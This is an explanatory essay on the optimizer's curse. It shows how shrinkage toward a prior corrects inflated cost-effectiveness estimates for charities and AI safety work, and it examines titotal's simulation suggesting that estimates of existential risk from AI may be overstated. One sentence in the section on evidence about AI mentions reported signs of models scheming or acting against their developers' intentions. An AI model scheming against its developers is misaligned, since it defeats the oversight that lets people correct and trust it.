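The calculation is simplest if the true values of projects and the errors in their estimates both follow normal distributions. The adjusted value is then a weighted average:

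adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1 ÷ (1 + error variance ÷ variance of true values)

The *shrinkage weight*, w, lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, and close to 0 if the errors are much larger.

In titotal's first simulation, the true values have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so the weight on the estimate is 10,000 / (10,000 + 2,500) = 0.8. With a prior mean of zero, an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For the speculative interventions, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200, the weight is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

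After this adjustment, titotal found that the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the top intervention as to overestimate it. When half the interventions were speculative, the evaluator now chose a grounded one 90% of the time. It chose correctly between the leading grounded and leading speculative interventions in 75% of runs, up from about 30%. The method works because each adjusted value is the average true value of all interventions that would receive the same original estimate, so choosing the highest adjusted value no longer favours interventions that the evaluator has overrated.

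The weight an estimate deserves depends on the spread of its errors relative to the spread of true values, so a large error doesn't always justify a large reduction. If one type of project has errors twice as large as another's, but its true values also vary twice as much, estimates for both types deserve the same weight. Someone who believes that AI safety projects differ enormously in value can therefore give substantial weight to very uncertain estimates of them without contradiction.

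### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued that the rougher an estimate is, the less it should move someone away from their prior. He was criticising donors who multiply several rough guesses and support whichever charity comes out highest. He rejected the argument, which such donors may make, that they can use a rough estimate as it stands because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

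One of Karnofsky's examples compares a new restaurant, which has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all with the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70. But BeerAdvocate offered no formal reason for adding ten reviews instead of one or 100. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

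Karnofsky also applied the formula to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people otherwise. If the victim multiplies the harm by any fixed probability that the threat is real, a large enough threat always justifies paying. Karnofsky supposed that the value of a person's possible actions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The stranger's claim implies that paying is worth X, but the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives the estimate a weight of 1/(1 + X²), so the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so a more extravagant threat gives the victim less reason to pay.

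Karnofsky distrusted rules of thumb such as dividing a doubtful estimate by ten, because a fixed discount doesn't account for how rough the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. He also rejected the argument that someone who knows little about a subject has no useful prior and can take the estimate roughly at face value. People know something about how much their own past actions have achieved, and even a vague prior matters when the estimate is vaguer.

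However, he thought donors could rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula. It isn't clear whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general, and nobody has reliable averages for any of them. He preferred to use an intuitive prior and say openly that he was doing so. He also gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, since independent errors partly cancel.

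### Objections at the time

Toby Ord, a co-founder of the donors' organisation Giving What We Can, agreed that estimates need adjusting towards a prior, but objected that Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value with a poor way of calculating it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay and now runs Anthropic, replied that the practical problem was still very general. He thought maximising expected value could be the right goal even if writing down probabilities and payoffs was usually a bad way to pursue it.

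Ord also argued that in cases like the mugging, the right prior is neither normal nor lognormal. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, an action 1,000 standard deviations better than average is practically impossible, so no rough estimate could make anyone expect one. But someone who gives a 1% chance that a grant is 1,000 times as good as malaria nets has accepted a prior with a much thicker tail. The formula can't be used to decide which prior is right, because it assumes a shape for the prior. Karnofsky replied that most of his argument didn't depend on a normal or lognormal prior.

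In a comment on the essay, David Barry showed how much the spread of the prior matters. He took a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for roughly $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of charities working on the disease. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the cost-effectiveness of the middle 95% spans one order of magnitude, and for about $4,500 if it spans four. Barry suggested that GiveWell and Giving What We Can disagreed largely because they made different assumptions about this spread.

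### Adjusting an AI safety estimate

When an estimate is the product of several factors, their errors multiply too, so the adjustment works better on a log scale. An evaluator takes the logarithm of the estimate, shrinks it towards the logarithm of a typical project's value, and converts the result back. In the invented research programme, the error in the product of five independent factors has a standard deviation of 0.68 orders of magnitude.

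Suppose the programme's estimated value is 100 times (two orders of magnitude above) that of a typical AI safety programme with the same budget. If true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.68² ÷ 0.5²), or 0.35. The adjusted estimate is then 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 orders of magnitude above the typical programme's value, or about 5 times that value. The table shows how the result changes with the spread of true values.

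| Spread of true values (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value, median (× typical) | Adjusted value, mean (× typical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 23 | 54 |

About two-thirds of programmes lie within a factor of three of the typical one if the spread is 0.5, and within a factor of ten if it is 1. Both spreads seem defensible for AI safety research, but they lead to very different expected values. If the estimate is 1.8 basis points for $10 million, the expected cost-effectiveness after adjustment is about $72 million per basis point with the narrower spread and $10 million with the wider one, a sevenfold difference.

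Both results fall short of Sempere's bar of $5.4 million. But if the funder counts expected deaths averted, both are far better than malaria nets in Nigeria, at roughly $90 and $13 per death compared with $4,300. This second conclusion mostly follows from the prior, under which a typical programme removes 0.018 basis points, or about $700 per death averted. A funder who doubts that typical AI safety work beats nets would need a lower prior, and would get a lower estimate of impact.

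A second estimate helps if its errors are independent of the first estimate's. If another evaluator used a different method and also got 100 times the typical value, averaging the two estimates would halve the error variance. With a spread of 0.5, the weight would rise from 0.35 to 0.52, and the median adjusted value from 5 to 11 times the typical value.

AI safety projects can share errors, such as a wrong figure for the chance of a catastrophe. An evaluator comparing these projects with each other should count only the errors in the other four factors, which gives a weight of 0.40 and a median of 6.4 instead of 5. Errors in all five factors count when the comparison is with malaria nets. Treating shared errors as independent therefore shrinks the differences between AI safety projects too much.

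Shrinking a positive value on a log scale always gives another positive value, so the adjustment can't allow for programmes that do net harm.

### A wrong-way reduction?

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, who was once the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He borrowed the writer David Chapman's term *wrong-way reduction*, which means replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be even more problematic. Such solutions often depend on something that people don't usually have.

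The Bayesian adjustment needs a well-founded prior, which evaluators lack. An organisation could derive one from records of many past projects that show both the value it predicted for each and a precise measurement of what each achieved. Christian Smith accepts that the method may work very well with such records. But few charities have measured their impact rigorously, and many of the causes effective altruists support are too new to have these records. Without them, an evaluator sees only the spread of the estimates, which reflects both real differences and errors, and must guess how much comes from each.

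He thinks the usual substitutes for data are little better. One is to treat every possibility as equally likely. This works for someone who knows a friend is waiting in a café one block away but doesn't know in which direction. It works badly for someone who knows a vitamin is effective at one dose and wants to predict the effect of triple that dose, because ignorance about the effect isn't evidence that every outcome is equally likely.

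Karnofsky's intuitive prior is another substitute. Christian Smith points out that anyone who can describe a prior distribution can put it into the formula, even if they can't justify it well. If Karnofsky couldn't do this, his intuition probably wasn't a prior in the mathematical sense, and calling the process Bayesian made ordinary critical thinking sound like an established method.

Funders still have to choose something, and Soares argued that people must eventually turn all their uncertainty into probabilities in order to act. Christian Smith quotes this argument and rejects it, answering that people can also decide by comparing several models, asking experts, learning more about the subject, or funding projects with measurable results to find out where their models work. But all of these methods are still subject to the optimizer's curse. For example, a funder who supports whichever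 project looks good under the most models will tend to pick one that several of those models overrate.

A stronger reply is that an evaluator who refuses to choose a prior still gives the estimate a weight. Using the estimate at face value gives it a weight of 1, which is right only if the estimate has no error or the true values are spread infinitely widely. Neither condition is realistic for AI safety projects. The evaluator can't know whether the weight should be 0.35 or 0.68, but either is more plausible than 1.

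Christian Smith's criticism is therefore most convincing against anyone who presents the adjusted figure as reliable. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the adjustment removes the bias only if the prior matches the real distribution of values. People who know little about a subject tend to choose a prior that is too wide, so they shrink high estimates too little and still expect too much from the top-ranked option. A prior that is too narrow shrinks high estimates too much, which could lead a funder to dismiss an exceptional project.

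### Estimating the prior from many evaluations

*Hierarchical models* can replace part of the guesswork with data. They treat the projects as a sample from a wider population and use all the estimates together to infer that population's average and spread. Smith and Winkler suggested such a model in 2006, and Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently used one for a related problem in 2007.

If true values and errors are independent, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. In titotal's simulation with only grounded interventions, the estimates would have a variance of about 12,500. An evaluator who knew that the errors had a variance of 2,500 could subtract it to get 10,000, the correct variance of the true values. The evaluator would then shrink each estimate towards the average of all the estimates, or towards a mix of that average and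 an earlier belief.

Technology companies can use these models because they run many randomised experiments on their own products. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a version with one scale shared by all experiments and another factor for each experiment, so it can shrink results by different proportions. But Pananos (2026) notes in *Musings About The Normal Normal Model* that the basic model doesn't allow for the correlated errors that arise when one experiment tests several variants against the same control group.

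To estimate how much true impact varies between programmes, AI safety funders would need many more evaluations than they are likely to have. Suppose the true spread is 0.5 orders of magnitude and the evaluator knows that the errors have a spread of exactly 0.68. With ten evaluated programmes, the inferred true spread would fall between zero and 0.94 nine times out of ten. An estimate of 100 times the typical value could then shrink to anywhere from 1 to 20 times that value. With 100 programmes, the inferred spread would usually fall between 0.30 and 0.65, and the adjusted estimate between 2 and 9 times the typical value.

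The size of the errors is harder to learn. An evaluator would normally compare past estimates with results, but there are no results for reductions in AI risk. A funder could instead ask several people to evaluate the same programme independently and see how far they disagree, but this would reveal only the errors they don't share. If all of them set the chance of a catastrophe ten times too high, their estimates could still agree closely. A hierarchical model would then shrink every estimate towards an average that is also ten times too high.

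Hierarchical models are more realistic for outputs than for reductions in risk. A funder that supports dozens of similar fellowships could count how many fellows later work in AI safety, estimate how much the programmes really differ, and use that estimate to shrink the most impressive results towards the average. The funder would still need another way to judge how much each additional researcher reduces the risk.

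### Why GiveWell adjusts the inputs instead

GiveWell has more data than any AI safety funder, but it doesn't apply a general correction to its results. Its researcher Adam Salisbury explained why in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023). He was responding to critics including Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work. Haber had recommended simulating the uncertainty in each model and basing decisions on a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th.

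Salisbury mainly argues that GiveWell already adjusts the inputs. GiveWell takes the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value because the trials were good and their results fairly consistent. For vitamin A supplements, where the trials may be weaker and the biological mechanism is less clear, it keeps only 74% of the measured effect, and it discounts the evidence for deworming far more heavily. Applying a general correction as well would count the same doubts twice. In titotal's example, an estimate of 250 lives should shrink to 200, but adjusting twice would give 160. For a speculative intervention, the second adjustment would reduce 50 to 10.

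GiveWell could remove its adjustments to the inputs and instead shrink the final result towards a prior for each programme. Salisbury thinks this would work in principle but not in practice. Researchers have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a whole deworming programme should be. They would also be more likely to miss simple mistakes if they left implausible inputs in the model and corrected only the result. Some inputs come entirely from judgement, so GiveWell's figures for those should already match what its staff believe.

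For similar reasons, GiveWell wouldn't automatically shrink a surprising result. If a model's estimates were 20 times the value of cash transfers for one programme and 10 times for another, and staff found the difference hard to believe, Salisbury would look for the inputs that caused it and check whether each was plausible, rather than simply lower the first figure to 15.

One such check found a problem in GiveWell's estimates for malaria nets. GiveWell lowers its estimate of how well nets work in places where mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide on them. It had simply averaged each country's test results, although results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100% of mosquitoes killed. The reduction was 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. Salisbury thought most of this gap was probably noise and that GiveWell might be sending too little money to Chad. One solution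 he proposed was to move each country's figure towards a regional average, which applies the same kind of shrinkage to a single input.

On a log scale, adjusting the inputs can have the same effect as adjusting the result. If an evaluator shrinks each of five factors towards its typical value with a weight of 0.35, their product shrinks with the same weight. Adjusting the inputs, however, lets people examine and dispute each adjustment separately.

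GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments are the right size, because it rarely observes the true values. titotal isn't fully convinced by GiveWell's defence and suspects that GiveWell still favours uncertain programmes, because it examines each programme separately and doesn't allow for having chosen among them. No further allowance would be necessary if every input already reflected all the evidence and a sound prior, but GiveWell's informal adjustments may be too small for the least certain programmes.

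A trial calculation suggests that leaving out part of the uncertainty can change how charities rank after the adjustment, even if the evaluator leaves out the same proportion for every charity. The contest entry *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied a normal prior to GiveWell's top charities. New Incentives, which offers cash incentives for childhood vaccination, had the second-highest estimate before the adjustment and the fourth-highest after it. It ranked third when the calculation included only a quarter of the uncertainty, and stayed second when it included an eighth. The entrant chose normal distributions for convenience, doubted that they were realistic, and has since stopped endorsing some of the essay's arguments.

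GiveWell's approach is harder to apply to AI safety because most of the inputs have no measured effect to discount. An evaluator who gives the invented programme a 10% chance of success may have already accounted for how often similar research has failed, and shrinking the estimate again would then be a mistake. But if the 10% is a hopeful guess about one appealing proposal, it needs shrinking. The funder can't tell which it is from the number alone, so they have to ask how the evaluator arrived at it.

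## Does selection inflate estimates of AI extinction risk?

The estimate for the invented research programme starts from a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, so any error in that figure carries through to the result. People often produce such figures while comparing several threats to humanity, so the optimizer's curse could inflate the estimate for whichever threat looks worst. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, published in June 2026, titotal used a simulation to estimate the possible size of this effect.

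### The simulation

titotal imagined a researcher who examines 100 threats and estimates the probability that each will cause human extinction. The true probabilities follow a *power law*, in which the density at a probability p is proportional to 1/p^a. titotal set the exponent a to 2 and left out threats below 1 in 10 million as trivial. So one threat in 10 has a true probability above 1 in a million, one in 100 has a true probability above 1 in 100,000, and so on.

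The researcher's estimate for each threat is the true probability multiplied by a lognormal error with a spread of two orders of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated the probability of the top-ranked threat at 6.64% when it was 0.00002%.

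titotal then changed the assumptions.

| Change from the main case | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
| Exponent of 1.5 and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | over 100 times |

As a rule of thumb, each extra order of magnitude in the errors made the overestimate about 100 times larger. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 had little effect, but lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overestimate noticeably. Even a researcher who tended to underestimate every threat a thousandfold overestimated the top one by at least a factor of ten. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined several favourable assumptions, such as a very low exponent, few threats, small errors and a strong bias towards optimism.

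Another version split the threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two. Both groups' true probabilities came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really a quarter as dangerous. titotal compares this with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal argues that if Ord considered his AI estimate much less certain than his nuclear one, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat.

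### Where the inflation comes from

Suppose the researcher puts a threat at 1%. With an exponent of 2, threats of around 0.01% are 100 times as common as threats of around 1%, and an error of a factor of 100 is 61% as likely as no error. So for every 1% threat that the researcher judges correctly, the researcher also gives a 1% estimate to about 61 threats of 0.01% and about 1,350 threats of one in a million.

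Larger errors are less likely, but there are more small threats for them to inflate. If a is the exponent and s is the spread of the errors in orders of magnitude, these two effects balance at an overestimate of

(a − 1) × 2.3 × s² orders of magnitude,

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. This is also how far an evaluator should lower a high estimate to correct it. With an exponent of 2, the correction is 9.2 orders of magnitude if the errors have a spread of two, and 2.3 if they have a spread of one. It shrinks to zero as the exponent approaches 1, where every order of magnitude contains equally many threats. A lognormal prior removes a fixed share of an estimate's distance from the typical value on a log scale, whereas a power law removes the same number of orders of magnitude from every high estimate.

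The lower bound of 1 in 10 million limits the correction. In the main simulation, the top estimate is usually around a few per cent, five to six orders of magnitude above the bound. A correction of 9.2 orders of magnitude would take it far lower than the bound allows, so the true value is usually just above the bound. Raising the exponent to 4 changes little because most of the true values were already close to the bound.

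The formula doesn't include the number of threats. Examining more threats raises the top estimate, but it doesn't change how far someone should lower an estimate of a given size. Someone who thought only about AI and arrived at 10% would need the same correction as someone who arrived at 10% after ranking 100 threats, if their priors and error sizes were the same. titotal expects some people to object that they never ranked anything, and replies that others ask them about AI only because someone else ranked it highly. That reply is unnecessary under the formula, because the correction applies even if nobody ranked the threats. The size of the correction does depend on how rare dangerous threats are in the model.

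### What the prior does to a 10% estimate

The table applies the same reasoning to a published estimate of 10%, with true values capped at 100%. The expected probability is the right figure for a funder whose programme would remove a fixed share of the risk. The last column uses it to recalculate the invented programme's cost per expected death averted, with the other four factors unchanged. For comparison, malaria nets in Nigeria cost about $4,300 per death averted.

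| Exponent | Error spread (orders of magnitude) | Lower bound | Median true probability | Expected probability | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 32,000 | $22,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 170 | $120 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 210 | $150 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 60 | 1 in 8 | $6 |
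| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 610 | $430 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 530 million | 1 in 270,000 | $185,000 |

With titotal's settings (first row), the expected probability is about 70 times the median. More than half of that expected probability comes from a 1 in 2,700 chance that the true risk is above 1%. For a funder, the median overestimate therefore exaggerates the problem. The 10% figure is more than 200,000 times the median but only about 3,000 times the expected probability. Correcting for a 3,000-fold overestimate still makes the programme more expensive per death averted than nets.

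The programme breaks even with nets at a risk of about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,000. Lowering the exponent to 1.5 or halving the error spread raises the expected risk well above that level.

titotal notes that the lower bound has no effect on the size of the overestimate. This is true inside the simulation, because moving the bound moves the true values and the estimates together. But a published estimate stays at 10% wherever an evaluator puts the bound. In the table, moving the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion reduces the expected probability more than 400-fold, and no evidence determines where it should be.

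Whether AI or nuclear war is the greater risk also depends on the prior. Suppose the estimates are 10% for AI, with an error spread of two orders of magnitude, and 0.1% for nuclear war, with a spread of one order of magnitude. With an exponent of 2 and titotal's lower bound, the expected probability is about 1 in 32,000 for AI and 1 in 14,000 for nuclear war, so nuclear war is the greater risk. With an exponent of 1.5, it is about 1 in 210 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, so the risk from AI is about five times as great.

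*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. That alone is no reason to lower the 10% figure, because unreliable estimates can also be too low. To argue that the figure is probably too high, titotal also has to assume that high risks are rare.

### Are high risks rare?

titotal's settings make them extremely rare. Each threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one of the 100 threats is that dangerous. A researcher who believed this would remain almost certain that AI was not such a threat unless the evidence against that view was extraordinarily strong.

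titotal chose a power law because many measures of danger roughly follow one, including the size of earthquakes, the energy of asteroid impacts, and deaths in wars and terrorist attacks. The exponents are mostly between 2 and 3. However, these data describe how often small and large events of the same kind occur. The simulation needs to know how the probability of extinction varies between different kinds of threat, such as asteroids and AI. A record of terrorist attacks can show that attacks with 1,000 deaths are much rarer than attacks with ten, but it can't show what share of all threats have a 10% chance of killing everyone. titotal acknowledges this gap and names the power law as the assumption most likely to be wrong.

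The exponent is uncertain even within one kind of event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over 50 years in which the exponent varied between about 1.5 and 3. With errors of two orders of magnitude, the formula gives a correction of 4.6 orders of magnitude for the lower exponent and 18.4 for the higher one.

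Dan Pandori commented that the simulation made the true risks too similar and the errors too large. Its true values mostly lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while its errors span about eight orders of magnitude. He thought the real difference between the most and least dangerous threats was much more than 100-fold. titotal responded with the version in the last row of the first table, where the true risks in one run differed by seven orders of magnitude and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

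Ord's estimates for natural hazards give Pandori some support. They range from 1 in a billion for a stellar explosion to 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano, a difference of five orders of magnitude among threats with relatively good evidence. Four hazards are too few to determine an exponent, and all four probabilities are far below 10%. But they suggest that the probabilities of real threats vary more than those in titotal's main case, which would make the correction smaller.

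Another commenter, Jim Buhler, questioned whether anyone has a prior that covers interventions from unrelated causes. An evaluator can compare a new health programme with many others and expect it to be fairly ordinary, but he doubted that there was a similar average across causes. The same doubt applies to a prior for threats, because the number of threats and their typical probability depend on which ones someone chooses to list. Adding many far-fetched dangers to the list makes high risks look rarer but provides no evidence about AI.

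### How large are the errors?

The size of the errors matters more than the exponent, because the formula squares it. titotal based the spread of two orders of magnitude on surveys in which people's answers differed by as much as 11 orders of magnitude on some questions. The errors could be larger than these differences if people share a mistake. They could also be smaller for a careful group than for everyone surveyed.

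Some of these answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When it instead gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number you have just seen. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the experiment doesn't show which one, or whether people who have studied the question for years would change their answers as much.

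Combining estimates reduces the errors that people don't share. If four people each put the risk at 10%, and their errors are independent with a spread of two orders of magnitude, the error in their average on a log scale has a spread of one order of magnitude. With an exponent of 2, this raises the expected probability from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 170. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of individual participants, though this result comes from short-term questions.

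### Did people identify AI risk independently?

titotal suspects that much of the error is shared. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about the dangers of AI more than a decade before effective altruists began to rank threats, and both influenced that movement. If they overestimated the risk, others may have repeated the error. People who found the risk alarming would also have been more likely to stay in the community and recruit others. This would explain why different groups keep putting AI near the top, although in the simulation the top threat usually changes from one run to the next.

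The history of concern about nanotechnology gives this account some support. In 1999, Yudkowsky considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest danger and expected it by 2015. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) discussed the dangers of both nanotechnology and machine intelligence. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference for the probability that various threats would cause human extinction by 2100. Nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI had the highest median estimates, at 5% each, followed by all wars combined at 4% and engineered pandemics at 2%. Ord's 2020 list has no separate entry for nanotechnology.

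At least one of the leading threats of 2008 therefore now looks overrated, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But people lowered their estimates for nanotechnology and raised them for AI. A persistent shared error would have kept both threats near the top, so people were responding to something besides the original ranking. Sandberg and Bostrom also advised caution about their figures. They left out people who didn't answer a question, some of whom may have meant zero.

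A commenter, Jack_S, rejected titotal's account. He argued that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone quantified or ranked it, and that others accepted the idea on its merits. He mentioned the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Chinese academics from different intellectual traditions. If their judgements are independent, a shared error is less likely.

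It is hard to tell how independent Hinton and Bengio's prominent warnings are, because they came long after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published theirs. But Hinton and Bengio know far more than most people about how AI systems work and could assess the arguments for themselves. The fact that some people worried about AI before anyone ranked it matters less, since the optimizer's curse also affects choices made without numbers.

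### Evidence about AI itself

The simulated researcher's only evidence about each threat is one noisy estimate. titotal imagines a different history in which early effective altruists worried about alien invasions, and their successors now debate how friendly the aliens would be. But nobody has found aliens, whereas companies are building increasingly capable AI systems. An evaluator who knows this shouldn't treat AI as a random choice from a list of 100 threats.

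In June 2026, Jack_S pointed to AI systems' observed ability to carry out cyberattacks, research on whether AI could help people engineer a pandemic, and signs of models scheming or acting against their developers' intentions. This evidence makes some steps in the argument for AI risk less speculative, such as the claims that capable systems exist and that some of them do things their developers didn't want. It gives much less support to the claim that people would permanently lose control of them.

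Daniel Friedrich raised a related problem for the correction in a comment. He asked which specific belief about AI he should change to arrive at a much lower risk estimate. He could become more confident that human-level AI is extremely hard to build, but he would then be making a bold prediction against current trends in order to be modest.

If capable AI that can plan is feasible and there are strong incentives to build it, Carlsmith's other four premises would need probabilities of about 7% or 8% each to produce an overall risk of 1 in 32,000. The superforecasters gave them 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Those estimates may be inflated too, but someone who accepts titotal's correction should be able to say which of them are too high.

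Future evidence may not settle the matter either. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that two theories can predict everything observed so far and still disagree completely about whether a catastrophe will happen. Further evidence then barely changes either side's prior, and it can even push the two sides apart. For example, if a company released a model that found many security flaws in software, someone who expected a catastrophe could see a dangerous new ability, while someone who didn't could see a way to make software safer.

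A reader replied that useful evidence is plentiful, because people who disagree about AI risk base their arguments on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that others can examine. The essay's author answered that more data helps only if the competing theories make different predictions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gives some support to both positions, because its early results showed which group had better predicted AI progress but not whose estimates of long-term risk were more credible.

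titotal accepts that nobody can check the simulation against true extinction probabilities, and suggests a partial test. Researchers could rank events whose probabilities are known to someone else, and then see whether their top estimates were too high by as much as the simulation predicts. Such a test could measure how large people's errors are when they have little evidence, but it couldn't show how common high risks are among real threats. The LessWrong author's suggestion deals more directly with AI. People who disagree would decide in advance which warning signs should raise or lower their estimates, so that neither side could reinterpret the evidence afterwards.

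## What does the record of charity evaluation show?

Evaluators of global health charities, unlike those of AI safety projects, can often revise old estimates using better data. If these revisions usually lowered the estimates, funders would have some reason to expect that AI safety estimates would also fall if re-examined. Most of the best-known revisions were downward, but the wider record is more mixed.

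### Five errors in a deworming estimate

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a large 2006 report on health spending, estimated that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Only hygiene promotion looked cheaper. In 2011, GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate, which contained five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, according to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*.

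Nearly all of the estimated benefit came from curing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. A badly labelled table led to two errors in the estimate of how many children had this symptom. The calculation counted all children at risk of the symptom as having it, which overstated the number about 20-fold. It also applied a count meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which added almost another factor of five. These two errors put the share of Latin American schoolchildren with the symptom at 22% instead of 0.23%. The severity weight was also wrong, because an official list had swapped two entries. The calculation used a weight of 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness, instead of 0.024. Together, the three errors made the burden of this symptom look about 1,850 times as large as it was.

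The problem came to light because the spreadsheet implied that this one symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren, while the official figure for all the effects of roundworm in the same group was 31,000. Even with such a large discrepancy, GiveWell had to correspond with six scholars over several months to find out what had gone wrong. The chapter had 18 authors, including many leading experts on these worms. GiveWell's own first attempt at a correction missed one of the five errors and added some new ones. Later, an outsider who worked through GiveWell's spreadsheets found a couple more mistakes, including another in the original deworming calculation, and described them in a post published by GiveWell (2013).

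GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, partly because it ignored long-term effects. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost. It still considered deworming a promising programme.

### How far to believe one trial

GiveWell's case for deworming rests mainly on a trial in Kenya that followed children into adulthood. The treated children went on to have incomes about 11% higher than the others. GiveWell would have expected an effect of about 1%, based on what it knew about how worms might affect earnings. It settled on 1.4%, which is the trial's result multiplied by 0.13. titotal notes that some critics consider the original result implausibly large.

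The multiplier differs from the shrinkage weight, which is the weight given to the trial's result. GiveWell's prior was 1%, the trial found 11%, and the adjusted value is 1.4%, so the trial's weight is only about 4% and most of the adjusted value comes from the prior. GiveWell also adjusts for the unusually heavy worm infections in the trial area. This second multiplier has averaged about 0.12 across the places where GiveWell's charities work, which reduces the expected gain in income to less than 0.2%.

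These adjustments can also raise an estimate. When GiveWell updated its figures for worm infections, its estimate for the END Fund, a charity that pays for deworming, rose from 4.8 to 10.5 times the value of cash transfers. Most of the increase came from Angola.

An outside critic prompted another change. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* pointed out that GiveWell assumed the income gains from deworming lasted 40 years without declining, although the trial's follow-ups suggested they shrank. The measured effect on earnings was about 26% after ten years and 4% after 20. GiveWell wasn't sure the decline was real, because the surveys were noisy and had measured income in different ways. It gave equal weight to both interpretations and lowered its estimate by 10%. In ten other studies of childhood programmes, it had found that the effect on income fell over time in three, rose in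 two and was mixed in five.

### StrongMinds and No Lean Season

The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on people's happiness, has also revised its estimates. In 2021 it rated StrongMinds, a charity that provides group therapy for depression in Africa, at 12 times the value of cash transfers. The figure fell to about 9 in 2022, when the institute added effects on the rest of the household, which raised the estimated value of cash transfers more than that of therapy. GiveWell reviewed the same evidence in 2023 and estimated 2.3. Later that year, after criticism of its methods, the institute redid its analysis with more trials and a stronger correction for unpublished results, and got 3.7. In 2024 it raised its estimate to about 5.

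In this case the evaluators had trials, but their estimates still differed by a factor of four at one point. Much of the disagreement was about how to combine the trials and how long the benefits last, questions that no single trial could settle.

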